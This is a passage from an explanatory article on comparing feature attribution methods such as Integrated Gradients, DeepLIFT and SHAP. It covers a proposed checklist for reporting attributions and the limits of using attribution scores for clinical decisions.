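IG and DeepLIFT with the same baseline are closer to the second case, because DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is effectively a one-step approximation of IG, as Ancona and colleagues describe it. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the two are equivalent within a single layer and describes DeepLIFT-Rescale as IG applied layer by layer.

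Agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT mainly shows that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer shortcut made little difference. It does not confirm that the baseline was sensible, because a bad baseline would affect both methods in the same way.

A method that rarely gives false positives is more useful than several similar methods. If lactate reached the top five in only 10% of the models that do not rely on it, a single top-five ranking would raise the probability that a model relies on it from 50% to 90%. Changing the lactate values and rerunning the model is better still, because it measures reliance directly.

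### When disagreement counts as evidence

Two methods may disagree simply because they are answering different questions. In their survey of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the table into the same features. For example, one may explain logits and the other probabilities, or one may score a whole category and the other its separate columns.
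2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or integration steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ once these choices match and approximation error cannot explain the difference.

For the third step, the tests by Goldwasser and Hooker can show whether sampling error could have changed the top-ranked features.

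A disagreement that remains after all four steps can help explain the model. For example, if IG and Shapley values still differ on a smooth model, the model must contain an interaction whose effect the two methods divide differently between features. The analyst can then vary the features in pairs to find it.

To make such comparisons possible, Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports attributions. They illustrate it with a TreeSHAP analysis of a credit-risk model:

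| | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data and output | boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | Features, grouping and display | 14 columns |
| 3 | Baseline | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| 4 | Treatment of absent features | marginal |
| 5 | Path or sampling method | exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| 6 | Mathematical properties satisfied and not satisfied | completeness, symmetry and several others |
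| 7 | Approximation error and random seeds | no sampling error |
| 8 | Effect of randomising the model or its data | similarity to the original scores below 0.1 |
| 9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | infidelity of 0.012 with random noise |
| 10 | Known problems that may apply | income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example shows how short such a report can be, though it omits the stability measure that item 9 calls for. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

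The checklist would make most disagreements between methods much easier to trace. But it doesn't require researchers to state which claim the attribution is supposed to support, or to check whether an equally accurate model would give a different explanation. They could complete all ten items and still use SHAP scores to predict what would happen if a patient's lactate fell.

### Screening and clinical decisions

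Attributions are most useful as a quick first screen for choosing which features to test directly. Testing five alternative values of each of 500 columns for 10,000 patients requires 25 million model outputs. If an attribution method first narrows the list to 20 columns, the tests require only one million. An analyst should also test some low-ranked columns, since a low score doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature.

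Screening can also reveal errors in the data. If a patient's record number ranks near the top of the attributions, something has probably gone wrong, and the analyst can investigate before anyone uses the model. Günther and colleagues accept attributions as a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, because an occasional false lead does little harm there.

They are much more critical of high-risk uses, in which people expect explanations to be reliable. A doctor may read SHAP scores as a guide to how acting on the highlighted feature would affect the patient. This reading assumes that the score shows how the prediction would change, and that a change in the prediction means a change in the patient's health. The lactate example shows that the first assumption can be false.

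The second can fail even if the analyst has rerun the model and knows exactly how the prediction would change. Haufe and colleagues describe a genetic condition that affects behaviour, where treating the behaviour may change the model's output without affecting the condition. They consider it irresponsible to base real interventions on changes that are known only to alter a model's output. Thackshanaramana adds that a different model with the same prediction may point to a different feature, so the choice of software could influence the choice of treatment.

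These objections are weaker when the decision is small and easy to reverse. A misleading high score for lactate wastes a few minutes if it prompts a nurse to check whether the laboratory value is correct, but it could harm the patient if it leads a doctor to start or withhold a treatment. The chart does not show which attributions are misleading.
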